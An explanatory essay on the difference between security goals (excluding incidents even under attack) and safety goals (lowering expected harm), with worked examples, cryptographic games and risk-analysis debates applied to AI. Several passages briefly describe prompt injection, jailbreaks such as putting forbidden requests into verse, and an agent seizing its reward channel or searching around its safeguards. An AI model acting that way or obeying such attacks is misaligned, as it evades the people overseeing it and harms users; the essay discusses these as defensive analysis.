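# Security versus Safety: Avoiding Incidents and Reducing Expected Harm in AI Systems

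## What safety and security mean

People want both safety and security from any system that can do damage, whether it is an aircraft, a chemical plant or a computer program that acts on its user's behalf. Engineers have built separate professions, standards and methods around each. Both groups now work on artificial intelligence (AI) systems, often with different ideas of success. Security specialists try to ensure that certain events never happen, even when someone is trying to cause them, while safety specialists try to keep harm acceptably low, weighting each possible harm by its probability. A system can therefore do well by one standard and badly by the other.

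Two imaginary systems, each handling a million tasks a year, illustrate the difference. System A causes exactly 1,000 harms every year, each of severity 1 on some agreed scale. System B has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing one harm of severity 500,000, and otherwise causes none. Which system is safer?

A produces 1,000 events a year. B's expected number, the average over a very long run of years, is 1/1,000 × 1 = 0.001, a million times fewer. The gap shrinks if we weight each event by its severity. A's expected harm is then 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 a year, and B's is 1/1,000 × 500,000 = 500, which is still lower. But B can cause 500,000 units of harm in a single year, 500 times A's maximum.

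| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected number of harms a year | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Expected harm a year | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harm in the worst possible year | 1,000 | 500,000 |

A firm and a regulator can choose differently between A and B without either miscalculating. The firm has good reason to pick A if it can absorb a thousand small mistakes a year but would not survive one disaster. The regulator has good reason to pick B if it adds up the harm from thousands of independent copies of the system.

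### The basic terms

An *undesired outcome* is any result that a person or organization wants to avoid, including trivial ones such as a rude reply or a late delivery. It is a *harm* if its *severity* passes a stated threshold. Severity is the size of the harm in an agreed unit, such as deaths, money or a rating. An *incident* is a single event that breaks a stated requirement or causes harm. People disagree about whether breaking a requirement is enough if nobody ends up worse off, for example when an intruder reads a company's files but never uses them.

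*Expected harm* is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of probability times severity. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on engineering vocabulary, defines risk itself this way and credits the definition to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre. Means and failure rates are *statistical risk measures*, which summarise ordinary experience. They can hide *tail risk*, the risk from the rarest and most severe outcomes. All of B's risk is tail risk. The example gives B's probability as 1 in 1,000, but for a real system someone would have to estimate it. Part of the uncertainty in that estimate would be *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from missing knowledge rather than from chance in the system itself.

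A *security goal* is to ensure that a defined class of incidents never occurs, even under attack. It requires a *threat model*, a description of who or what could cause the incident, and with what access and resources. A *safety goal* is to reduce expected harm to an accepted level. It becomes a *safety target* when its author specifies the maximum level of risk allowed for the system, along with the outcome, measure and evidence that the level refers to.

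### Intent, direction and goal

Writers most commonly distinguish safety from security by intent, treating accidents as safety problems and attacks as security problems. Most do not distinguish the two by their goals. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies the distinction by intent to AI. It defines safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A medical model that resists data theft may still give biased diagnoses, and a self-driving car that behaves well on the road may still be vulnerable to remote hijacking.

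Message transmission illustrates the difference between safety and security. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives and rejects the message if the numbers differ. This catches errors caused by noise, but it doesn't stop Eve, who wants to change the message on purpose, because she can compute a new checksum for her altered text. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on both the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold. In both cases the harm is that Bob trusts a false message, but preventing it takes different methods.

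Intent also affects how well past incidents predict future ones. In a chapter of *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (Bieder and Pettersen Gould, 2020), Blokland and Reniers point out that accidents repeat themselves, so safety engineers can use statistics. For security, they recommend tools such as game theory instead, because opponents keep inventing new tactics, which makes past frequencies a poor guide.

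The distinction between safety and security is less clear when the AI system itself has goals. Lin and colleagues classify misaligned objectives, meaning goals that differ from what people intended, as a safety problem, even in a future system that pursues them with superhuman ability. By their rule, the harm is unintended because no malicious person is involved. Yet such a system might search for a way around its safeguards, much as Eve does, and defences designed only for random error would then fail for the same reason the checksum does.

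Other writers distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety means that the system does not harm its surroundings, and security means that the surroundings do not harm the system. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, takes this formula from Bloomfield and Rushby and grants that it is not a complete definition. Direction and intent give the same classification in easy cases, such as a thief who copies a model's weights (security) or a chatbot that gets a drug dose wrong (safety), but they differ in others. If a flood destroys a data centre, the damage comes from outside, so it is a security matter by direction, although nobody intended it. If a user talks a chatbot into helping with a poisoning, the harm goes outwards, so it is a safety matter by direction and a security matter by intent.

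*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) combines two distinctions, "system–environment" and "malicious–accidental", which give the framework its name. It covers three paths of damage: from the system to its environment, from the environment to the system, and from the system to itself. Each can be malicious or accidental, which gives six cells. The paper places the official definitions from three sectors (the power grid, nuclear generation, and telecommunications and data networks) in these cells and finds inconsistencies and overlaps. SEMA is most useful as a translation aid. Two engineers who disagree about whether something is "a security problem" can identify which cell it belongs in and check whether they disagree about anything besides the term.

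Under any of these distinctions, safety and security problems can still cause each other. Zhao describes a cyberattack that disables a train's brakes, and notes that protective features such as remote diagnostic interfaces and emergency maintenance passwords give attackers new ways in. Security measures can also cause problems. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* describes a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's motion triggered the device, and the cars would not start on arrival.

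From here on, the terms *security goal* and *safety goal* follow the distinction by goal, which is independent of the distinctions by intent and by direction. Intent and direction classify the causes and paths of damage. A goal is a standard of success, and either standard can apply to any cause. A bank that tolerates a certain yearly loss to card fraud has set a safety goal against criminals. Leveson's chapter in Bieder and Pettersen Gould includes the constraint that a bomb must never detonate without positive action by an authorised person, which is a security goal that covers a short circuit as well as a saboteur. A security goal can also apply in either direction. A developer can aim never to lose a model's weights to a thief, or never to let the model give out a recipe for a toxin.

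We can assess systems A and B against safety and security goals without information about intent or direction. If the safety goal is at most 600 units of expected harm a year, B meets it and A does not. Whether they meet a security goal depends on the class of incidents it covers. If the class is "any harm", A breaks the goal every year, and B also fails because its harm is rare but still possible. If the class is "any harm above severity 100,000", A meets the goal and B fails. If an attacker could trigger B's one great harm at will, the figure of 1 in 1,000 would no longer give its probability, which is why security goals call for reasoning about the worst case.

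The same distinction applies to Alice's checksum. A 32-bit checksum lets through roughly one in four billion thoroughly scrambled messages, which is good enough for most safety goals, but it also lets through every message Eve forges.

These terms can be confusing because "security" suggests an opponent in ordinary speech. Many safety engineers would be surprised to hear that a rule against short circuits serves a security goal. The words "even under attack" keep some of the ordinary meaning.

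### Unsettled usage

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines safety as freedom from accidents in her chapter in Bieder and Pettersen Gould. An accident is any undesired or unplanned event that results in what the system's stakeholders define as a loss. Her lecture slides explicitly include intentional losses, so the definition covers attacks. She accepts that safety and security differ in intent, but thinks the difference matters little for prevention, citing Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

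The loss there was broken centrifuges. The constraint that a centrifuge must never spin above its maximum speed would have prevented it. The dangerous command is "increase speed" when the machine is already at the maximum. A controller might issue that command because a faulty sensor or an attacker has given it a false speed reading. Leveson proposes a mechanical limiter or an analogue speed gauge, either of which would help in both cases. For her, an attack adds a few causes to the analysis but doesn't change the rest of the procedure. The argument is strong where a physical stop can rule out the bad state whatever the cause. It is weaker for Alice and Bob, where one device defends against noise and a different one defends against Eve.

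Leveson defines "safety" as freedom from losses, which is an absolute standard. Her goal is therefore a form of incident avoidance, closer to a security goal than to a safety goal. American launch authorities instead require the expected probability of a casualty per flight to stay below a threshold, as *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles* (Rising and Leveson, 2018) describes. Rising and Leveson object to the calculations behind such numbers. Engineers often use fault trees, which combine the failure probabilities of individual components. They usually leave software out because it does not break down at random, even though it has contributed to many modern launch accidents.

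That is a serious objection to particular numbers, but the absolute definition cannot rank A against B, because neither is free from losses and so both are unsafe. Blokland and Reniers broadly define safety as a condition where the likelihood of negative effects on people's objectives is low. Read literally, that definition ignores severity, so B is safer by a factor of a million. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which Zhao cites, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where risk combines the probability and severity of harm. Under that definition, nobody can answer the question until someone decides what is tolerable. Leveson writes that no definition is right or wrong and that the test is which one helps people solve the problem. Hers helps an engineer who is looking for causes to remove, but is less helpful to a buyer who has to choose between two imperfect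 products.

Writers on AI disagree in much the same way. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), a guide for teams that deploy AI systems able to take actions, uses safety as the umbrella term for preventing unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial", and security for protecting the system and its assets from attackers. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker might hide instructions in a document that an AI system reads and obeys. Lin and colleagues classify this as a security failure that may lead to a safety failure. The agentic framework also classifies it as a security failure, but maps the weakness to the harm that people suffer and analyses the whole chain as part of safety. Lin and colleagues also note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 treats malicious use as a safety issue.

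Chinese uses *anquan* for both safety and security, and Zhao wants technical writers to keep it for safety and adopt *anbao* for security. Schön (2010), in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, complains that French *sécurité* translates both words and confuses even well-informed readers. Other French speakers do separate them. The French presentation of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book, for example, uses *sécurité* for the risks intrinsic to an industry and *sûreté* for threats from outside.

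English has separate words for safety and security, but people don't agree on how they differ. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, the AI Security Institute, and stressed national security and criminal misuse. Zhao takes the change as evidence that the words are not interchangeable. It does show that officials saw a difference, but not that they, Leveson and Lin would all define it the same way.

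Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception. They expect most researchers to agree with it when asked, but argue that many people in AI safety speak as if the field dealt only with catastrophic risks from future systems, or as if it were a branch of safety engineering. Work on bias, privacy and misinformation is then marginalized. They think the definition matters because the boundary of a field affects which research gets priority and which experts politicians listen to.

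In the running example, a field that looks only for catastrophes would study B and ignore A. The Safety Conception covers both and does not rank them. Suppose one team can halve the number of A's harms and another can remove B's only path to disaster. Each saves 500 units of expected harm a year. The first team prevents 500 actual harms every year, while the second removes a possible loss of 500,000 units that would most likely never have happened.

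## Security goals: ruling out incidents

Suppose a company builds an AI assistant that reads its customers' email and can send messages for them. To set a security goal, the company first names a property to protect, such as that the assistant never forwards a mailbox to anyone the customer has not approved. It then writes a threat model. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) lists the parties whose misbehaviour can corrupt such a system: the model's provider, the websites that supplied its training data, its customers, and any outside document or service it reads. For an email assistant, outside documents include anything a stranger sends.

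The attacker can choose any input the threat model allows. The company therefore has to assume that someone will try as many wordings of a malicious email as they like and send the one that works, so it judges the assistant by its worst result. If the assistant handles 999,999 emails correctly but forwards the mailbox in response to the millionth, it has failed.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier describes the *security mindset* as thinking about how to make things fail, whereas ordinary engineers think about how to make them work. In *AI safety mindset*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes Schneier's reaction to SmartWater, a liquid with a code unique to its owner, who is supposed to paint it on valuables as proof of ownership. Schneier thought a better idea would be to paint his own SmartWater on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

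Security goals hold a system to its worst result because an attacker can seek that result out. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that accidents and attacks call for different mathematics. Like Blokland and Reniers, they trust past frequencies as a guide to accidents but not to attacks, and they add that attackers target the weakest point. If chance triggers a fault once in a million uses, an attacker who controls the route to that fault can trigger it every time. The one-in-a-million figure is an average over inputs that nobody chose for their effect, so it doesn't apply to an attacker's inputs.

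This also changes what counts as evidence. Qi and colleagues observe that in AI security research, one successful *adaptive* attack, meaning one designed against the particular defence, is often enough to discredit that defence. They cite a series of papers from 2016 to 2022 in which this happened. Safety researchers are more forgiving of individual failures, because a measure that prevents half of all accidents is worth having.

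A measure can improve safety without providing security. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests by collecting examples of such requests and adjusting the model until it is less likely to comply. Qi and colleagues accept that this reduces accidental harm, but report that attackers easily get round it with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to defeat the refusals. Rescorla mentions researchers who jailbroke a variety of models by putting the forbidden request into verse. The training may still be useful despite these jailbreaks, but a low failure rate on ordinary requests doesn't show that it will stop an attacker.

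### The minimax rule

Let L(d, a) be the loss when the defender has chosen design d and the attacker carries out attack a. Let T be the set of attacks that the threat model allows. Someone who wants to reduce accidents picks the design with the smallest average loss over ordinary use. Qi and colleagues describe security as a *minimax* problem instead, in which the defender looks for the design that achieves

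min over d of [ max over a in T of L(d, a) ].

For the inner part, the defender finds the most damaging attack on each design and records the loss. The defender then chooses the design with the smallest loss. The attacker moves second in this calculation, so they can tailor the attack to the design. *Adversarial training*, which Qi and colleagues give as the classic example, works the same way. At each step, an inner search finds the small change to an input that most increases the model's error, and training then adjusts the model to reduce its error on the altered input.

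Yudkowsky makes a similar point in terms of logic. A bridge builder needs one design that stands up, while a security engineer needs one that withstands every attack the opponent can think of. The security engineer's goal is harder to achieve, and it is harder to confirm because a long run of failed attacks does not prove that the next one will fail.

Suppose an attacker controls one task a year in each of systems A and B. With A, they can at most turn a harmless task into a harmful one, which raises the year's loss from 1,000 to 1,001. With B, they can set off the disaster, and the loss is 500,000. B's worst-case loss is almost 500 times A's, so A is the better choice under the minimax rule, even though B has half of A's expected harm when nobody attacks.

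That result depends on the threat model. An attacker who controls k tasks can raise A's loss to at most 1,000 + k. If B's disaster can happen only once a year, B's maximum loss stays at 500,000 however many tasks the attacker controls. Once k passes 499,000, about half of all tasks, the rule picks B. Two engineers who agree on every fact about A and B can therefore recommend different systems if they assume different attackers.

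### Security as a game

Cryptographers have the most exact version of a security goal, and they learned from experience to want one. Yudkowsky quotes Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, on a cipher he devised in college and thought even intelligence agencies could not break. Years later, Zimmermann found the same cipher in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in code-breaking.

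Modern cryptographers define security by a game between the scheme and an attacker. In rough outline, the game for Alice and Bob's message authentication code lets Eve ask for the correct codes of as many messages as she likes. She wins if she then produces a valid code for any other message. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has only a *negligible* chance of winning. "Efficient" means that the attacker's computing time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length, and "negligible" means that the chance shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the key length.

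Eve can always guess. One blind guess at a 128-bit code succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 3 × 10^38, so even here "never" means "with a probability too small to matter". This is a security goal because the bound covers every strategy open to an efficient Eve. The only randomness in the calculation comes from the scheme and from Eve's own guessing. Its main source is the secret key, which Alice and Bob drew at random and Eve cannot influence.

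*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) tries to define such a game for AI systems. It reduces a system to two procedures, one that learns a model from data and one that uses the model to answer a prompt in a given context, such as the developer's instructions or a retrieved document. A list of flags sets what the attacker can do, such as see the finished model, tamper with the training data, plant material in the context or merely send queries.

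Who wins depends on a *predicate* φ, a function that takes the prompt, the context and the result, and returns true if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and false otherwise. The attacker wins by producing a result for which φ is false. A second predicate disallows trivial wins, such as training a model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

In Eve's game, a computer can check whether her code is valid, but no computer can check φ, which Villa and colleagues state is not implementable. Their theorems therefore hold only under conditions that nobody can fully verify. One theorem concerns a system made of two models, a "creative" one that proposes answers and a "boring" one that accepts or rejects them. If each model is reliable and secure for its own part of φ, the combination is reliable and secure for the whole. That gives engineers a sound reason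 to split up the problem, but they still face the original difficulty of showing that the second model recognises a harmful answer.

The definition also allows some failures when there is no attacker. Villa and colleagues call a system *p-complete* if it gives valid results with probability at least p when nobody interferes, and they count only the failures that an attacker adds to the baseline rate of 1 − p. A system with p = 0.999999 that handles a million tasks a year could give attackers no advantage and still produce one invalid result a year on average. That result could be a useless answer or a recipe for a toxin, because φ returns only true or false and doesn't distinguish between them. Ruling out the recipe requires a bound on the baseline failure rate as well as on the attacker's advantage.

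### Whether an incident needs a victim

Qi and colleagues argue that a model's guardrail is itself a property worth protecting, so an attacker who breaks it has caused a security failure whether or not the model's output is useful. They are responding to critics who see little point in worrying about jailbreaks because a jailbroken model that explains how to build a bomb gives naive and impractical instructions, which leave nobody worse off. Qi and colleagues expect broken guardrails to cause more harm as models become more capable, and they want defenders to have practised by then. Two years later, Rescorla wrote that existing models were already useful to attackers, for example in mounting sophisticated cyberattacks, which weakens the critics' premise.

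Yudkowsky supports the same view with a story from the computer scientist Ed Felten. Companies that did not want replies to their automated emails often gave a sender address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, along with bounced emails containing bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies must have thought the lost replies were harmless. Felten recommends fixing such failures without first working out how they could hurt anyone, because an attacker may be better at that than the defender. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat every crash as a security flaw for a similar reason.

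Others tie security incidents to harm. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an opinion post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats every security incident as a harm event but not every harm event as a security incident. A camera that fails to recognise people with certain facial features as human may harm them without any attack. If burglars alter their faces so that a home security camera doesn't recognise them, the harm involves an attacker, and investigators also need to know how easy the trick is, how many people know about it and which other products contain the same component. The answers affect whether to publish the weakness. If attackers already know it well, a public warning adds little risk, but if few of them do, the maker may prefer to keep quiet until it has a fix.

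The two views differ on whether a jailbreak that yields a useless recipe is a security incident. Qi and colleagues would count it, but on a literal reading of the OECD post it isn't one. The wider view seems more practical for a security goal, because harmless breaches usually come before harmful ones, and a developer who records them can fix a weakness before it hurts anyone. But the number of breaches is a poor guide to damage, since a hundred jailbreaks that produce rude poems would look worse than one that produces a working toxin recipe. The record should therefore include the severity of each breach, even if it is zero.

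### Worst-case thinking without an attacker

Researchers in *alignment*, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, often assume the worst case even when no human is attacking. They do this for several reasons, only some of which justify the assumption.

One reason is that the AI system may act as the opponent. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an agent that maximises a numerical reward. Hutter imagined that programmers would train the agent by controlling its reward. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the reward channel. This requires no malfunction or intruder, because a powerful search for high reward finds the gap in the design just as an attacker would. Worst-case thinking is then as appropriate as it is against Eve, but only for systems that search widely enough to find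 such gaps.

A different argument is that most of the systems a training process could produce may be unsafe. This argument doesn't assume an opponent, but it only supports an estimate of how likely an unsafe system is, not an assumption of the worst case. If half of the possible systems are safe and training favours neither kind, the developer has an even chance of getting a safe one. An opponent who could choose among those systems would always choose an unsafe one.

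Cryptographers also assume the worst for convenience. They suppose that somebody reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works under that assumption also works under milder ones. The same reasoning applies without an attacker, because the average loss can never exceed the maximum loss. A design that is acceptable in the worst case is therefore acceptable on average, but such a design may not exist. In machine learning, no method predicts well on every conceivable problem, so researchers have to decide which features of a situation to treat as worst-case and which to estimate from data.

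Some researchers study bad scenarios because they think their work matters most there. Suppose the chance of success, P, follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises with progress on the problem. Its slope is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when P is 1 or 99 per cent. A little progress therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50 per cent as at 1 or 99 per cent. By this reasoning, optimists should prepare for a somewhat worse world than they expect and pessimists for a better one, so the argument gives little support for assuming the worst.

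Unlikely failures can also add up. If a hundred independent failures each have a 1 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. That is a good reason to examine every one of them, and so is planners' general tendency to be too optimistic. But these are both reasons to correct an estimate of risk, whereas an opponent makes the probabilities irrelevant.

### Finite budgets

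The main objection to security goals is that no real system excludes every incident, and money spent against one attack is not available against another. Rescorla concedes the first point for AI agents, writing that nobody knows how to secure them completely and that the best current practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. For example, the email company could have ordinary software block any message to an unapproved address, whatever the model tries to send. This keeps the security goal but makes it depend on a component simpler than the model. It works only if the company can do without the assistant writing to unapproved addresses.

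An absolute standard can also keep the people who apply it from making decisions. *How Much Is Enough?*, a study of risk management in computer security, blames the "binary view of security" among early risk modellers for endless assessment, disagreement and gridlock. Qi and colleagues add that an organisation preoccupied with strong attackers may neglect cheap measures that a determined attacker could bypass but that would prevent accidents. A later section describes cases in which avoiding incidents leads to more deaths.

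Risk-based security starts with how much to spend. Schneier (2008), in *Security ROI*, explains the classic method, *annualised loss expectancy*. The company estimates the full cost of an incident, including damage to its reputation, and multiplies it by the chance of the incident in a year to get the amount it should spend on prevention. If a unit of severity costs B's owner one dollar, B's accidental disaster justifies spending up to $500 a year. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the figure would be $5,000, so the method needs an accurate estimate of the probability.

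The same calculation can include attackers. Let q be the chance that somebody who controls one task attacks in a given year, and assume that they cause as much harm as they can. A's expected harm is then at most 1,000 + q, while B's is 500 + 499,500q. These are equal when q is about 0.001, so B is better if such an attack happens less than about once in a thousand years, and A is better otherwise.

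A company can also keep the security goal but limit the attacker's budget. It might require that nobody with $100,000 and a month can extract a mailbox, then hire testers under the same limits. Cryptographers similarly assume that an eavesdropper has limited computing time. Conditional value at risk, a common risk measure, is equivalent to assuming an opponent with limited power to change the probabilities.

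The figure q is the weak point in the first approach. American agencies faced the same problem after the terrorist attacks of 2001, when they ranked targets by multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula ignores correlations among the three factors. In B, for example, the disaster is so large that it may attract attackers, so a high consequence raises the threat. Cox also objects that the resulting risks cannot be added across targets, that the scores cannot show how best to divide a budget, and that the inputs are subjective and ambiguous.

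Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that an estimate can even become wrong because the attacker learns it. Suppose the defender's experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the two ranked most likely, because the defender may be ready for them, so their probability falls to zero. The attacker also avoids the bottom two, because they may be too hard, and carries out the one in the middle.

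Another of Brown and Cox's examples shows that keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem. An attacker can attempt plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 per cent chance. (These plans are unrelated to systems A and B.) Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut that to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. The attacker wants only to succeed, and may be able to find out in advance whether a plan will work. A conventional analysis that ignores this possibility would put the whole budget into defending against B, which has the higher chance of success. Brown and Cox's numbers give the following expected deaths.

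| What the attacker can find out | Defend A heavily | Defend B heavily | Defend both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will succeed | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will succeed | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Defending B is best only if the attacker can't find out anything. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn may prefer to defend both plans, which caps expected deaths at 144,000. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of *robust optimisation*, in which the defender minimises the largest expected loss over all the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. This combines the two approaches by keeping probabilities for the plans' success and applying minimax to the attacker's knowledge.

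Cox's alternative is a two-level model. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence based on those responses. If the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, this is the same as the minimax rule. If the attacker is a thief who wants money, the best response may do far less damage than the worst possible attack, and minimax would overstate the danger. Bier (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, likewise makes the *defensibility* of a set of targets depend on how much attacker and defender each value them, and on whether the threat adapts or strikes at random. She notes that making a target less vulnerable is not always worth the cost.

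Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defend the product formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They accept that terrorists adapt and that game theory may help. But governments have to divide limited resources among many possible investments, and Ezell and colleagues consider expected consequences a useful first indicator. In their view, every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns a terrorist or a failing pump. Brown and Cox reply that terrorists, unlike pumps, do their own research before they act.

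The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) mostly agreed with the critics. It accepted that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence but rejected simply multiplying them, because an intelligent opponent attacks where vulnerability and consequence are high. Analysts will overrate a defence if they forget that attackers can switch targets, and underrate it if they forget that attackers can give up. But the review also found that fully game-theoretic methods were not ready for problems of realistic complexity. It still considered the three factors useful for organising information, but outside natural disasters it found none of the department's methods adequate for making decisions.

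## Safety goals: lowering expected harm

The company with the email assistant could also set a safety goal. It would list what can go wrong, then estimate how often each outcome happens by accident and how much damage it does. Suppose the assistant handles a million tasks a year and the company measures damage in dollars.

| Outcome | Expected number a year | Severity of each | Expected harm a year |
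|---|---|---|---|
| Misses an urgent email | 1,000 | $5 | $5,000 |
| Sends a message to the wrong person | 200 | $50 | $10,000 |
| Forwards a whole mailbox to a stranger | 0.1 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | | | $35,000 |

If outcome i happens f_i times a year on average and has severity s_i, the total is

R = f_1 s_1 + f_2 s_2 + … + f_n s_n.

The goal is R ≤ R*, where R* is the accepted level. If the company accepts $25,000 a year, the assistant is $10,000 over.

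The company then looks for the measure that removes the most expected harm per dollar. A filter that blocks unapproved addresses costs $5,000 a year and stops nine in ten mailbox leaks, which removes $18,000 of expected harm, or $3.60 per dollar. A prompt that asks customers to confirm the recipient costs $4,000 and halves the number of misdirected messages, which removes $5,000, or $1.25 per dollar. Better detection of urgent email costs $3,000 and removes only $2,000. The company should buy the filter, which meets the goal by itself. The prompt may still be worth adding, but the company has to recalculate its benefit first, because the filter already stops some misdirected messages.

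Professional risk analysts usually call R the *risk*. This usage became standard after the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an American assessment of accidents at nuclear power plants. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) distinguishes this meaning from four others. "Risk" can also refer to an unwanted event (lung cancer), its cause (smoking), its probability (a chance of up to 50 per cent that smoking shortens a smoker's life), or the fact that someone is making a decision with known probabilities. In the table above, the mailbox leak is the smallest risk by probability but the largest by expected harm.

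### Harm and uncertainty in machine learning

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) applies a definition of safety from the philosophy of engineering to machine learning. The definition follows the usual practice of counting an outcome as harm only if it is severe enough, and it treats risk as expected harm. Under this definition, safety requires reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty, including uncertainty about harms that nobody expected.

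The threshold can change which system looks safer. If it is between 1 and 500,000, none of system A's mistakes count as harms, so its expected harm falls from 1,000 to zero, while B's stays at 500. A then looks safer than B.

Developers of machine learning systems already minimise an average. They choose the model h with the smallest mean loss over m training examples,

(1/m) × [L(h(x_1), y_1) + … + L(h(x_m), y_m)],

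where x_i is an input, y_i is the right answer and L measures how far the model's answer is from it. This resembles R, but Varshney and Alemzadeh explain why a low average loss doesn't establish safety. L usually measures an error in prediction, such as a squared difference, and not what the error does to anyone. The training examples may come from a different population than the one that will use the model. Even if the population is right, rare cases may hardly appear in the data, so the model's behaviour there depends on assumptions in its design. And someone who uses a model only a few times may do much worse than the average.

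Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, concludes that minimising average loss is enough for applications such as choosing a news story for a web page, where mistakes do little harm and developers can learn from billions of clicks. It is not enough for medical diagnosis or prison sentencing, where mistakes are serious and data are scarcer. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it answers many trivial questions, for which minimising average loss works well, but also a few about drug doses, where a mistake could cause serious harm.

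One way to lower expected harm is to let the model decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Developers usually have it do this when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers, where the model's confidence is low. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that this criterion fails in regions with no training data, because the boundary's position there is itself a guess. They recommend sending any case with a rare combination of features to a person, however confident the model is.

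### Equal risk, unequal knowledge

Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson defended the underlying definition in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006). Möller gave the main reason in *Analysing Safety* (2005), which is that every evaluation of risk is in practice an estimate, so defining safety as the inverse of risk leaves out gaps in the knowledge behind that estimate.

Suppose two suppliers sell versions of system B, and each estimates the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 a year. The old version has had 100 disasters in 100,000 years of combined operation. The new version has no record. Its engineers think there is a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is 1 in 10,000, and a 10 per cent chance that they have overlooked a flaw that makes it 91 in 10,000. The average is

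0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0091 = 0.001,

so both versions have an expected harm of 500 a year.

If the engineers' percentages are right, someone who buys one copy for one year has no reason to prefer either version, but someone who buys a thousand copies does. The expected number of disasters among the thousand copies is one a year with either version. However, either every copy of the new version has the flaw or none does, which makes many disasters in the same year more likely. The chance of five or more in a year is about 0.4 per cent with the old version and 9.5 per cent with the new one.

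The percentages may also be wrong. If the engineers should have estimated a 30 per cent chance of a flaw, the new version's expected harm is about 1,400 a year instead of 500. A similar correction would not change the old version's estimate much, because that estimate comes from a long record. I would call the old version safer for that reason, and so would most buyers.

Reducing uncertainty can also make a system look worse. If tests reveal the flaw, the estimate for the new version rises to 4,550 a year, although the system itself hasn't changed. The buyer is still better off, because they can now refuse it or have it repaired.

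Engineering practice supports the same view. Möller (2006), in *Safety and decision-making*, argues that several common safety principles make full sense only if engineers are trying to reduce uncertainty as well as risk. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the example of *safety factors*. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the greatest load its designers expect. The margin covers heavier loads and weaker materials, which engineers can partly describe with probabilities. It also covers human error, unknown ways of failing and mistakes in the theory behind the calculations, which the calculations themselves can't easily account for.

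Hansson also imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The estimated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion per life saved, and the money would save far more people elsewhere. He thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. The builders of the *Titanic* trusted its watertight compartments and provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

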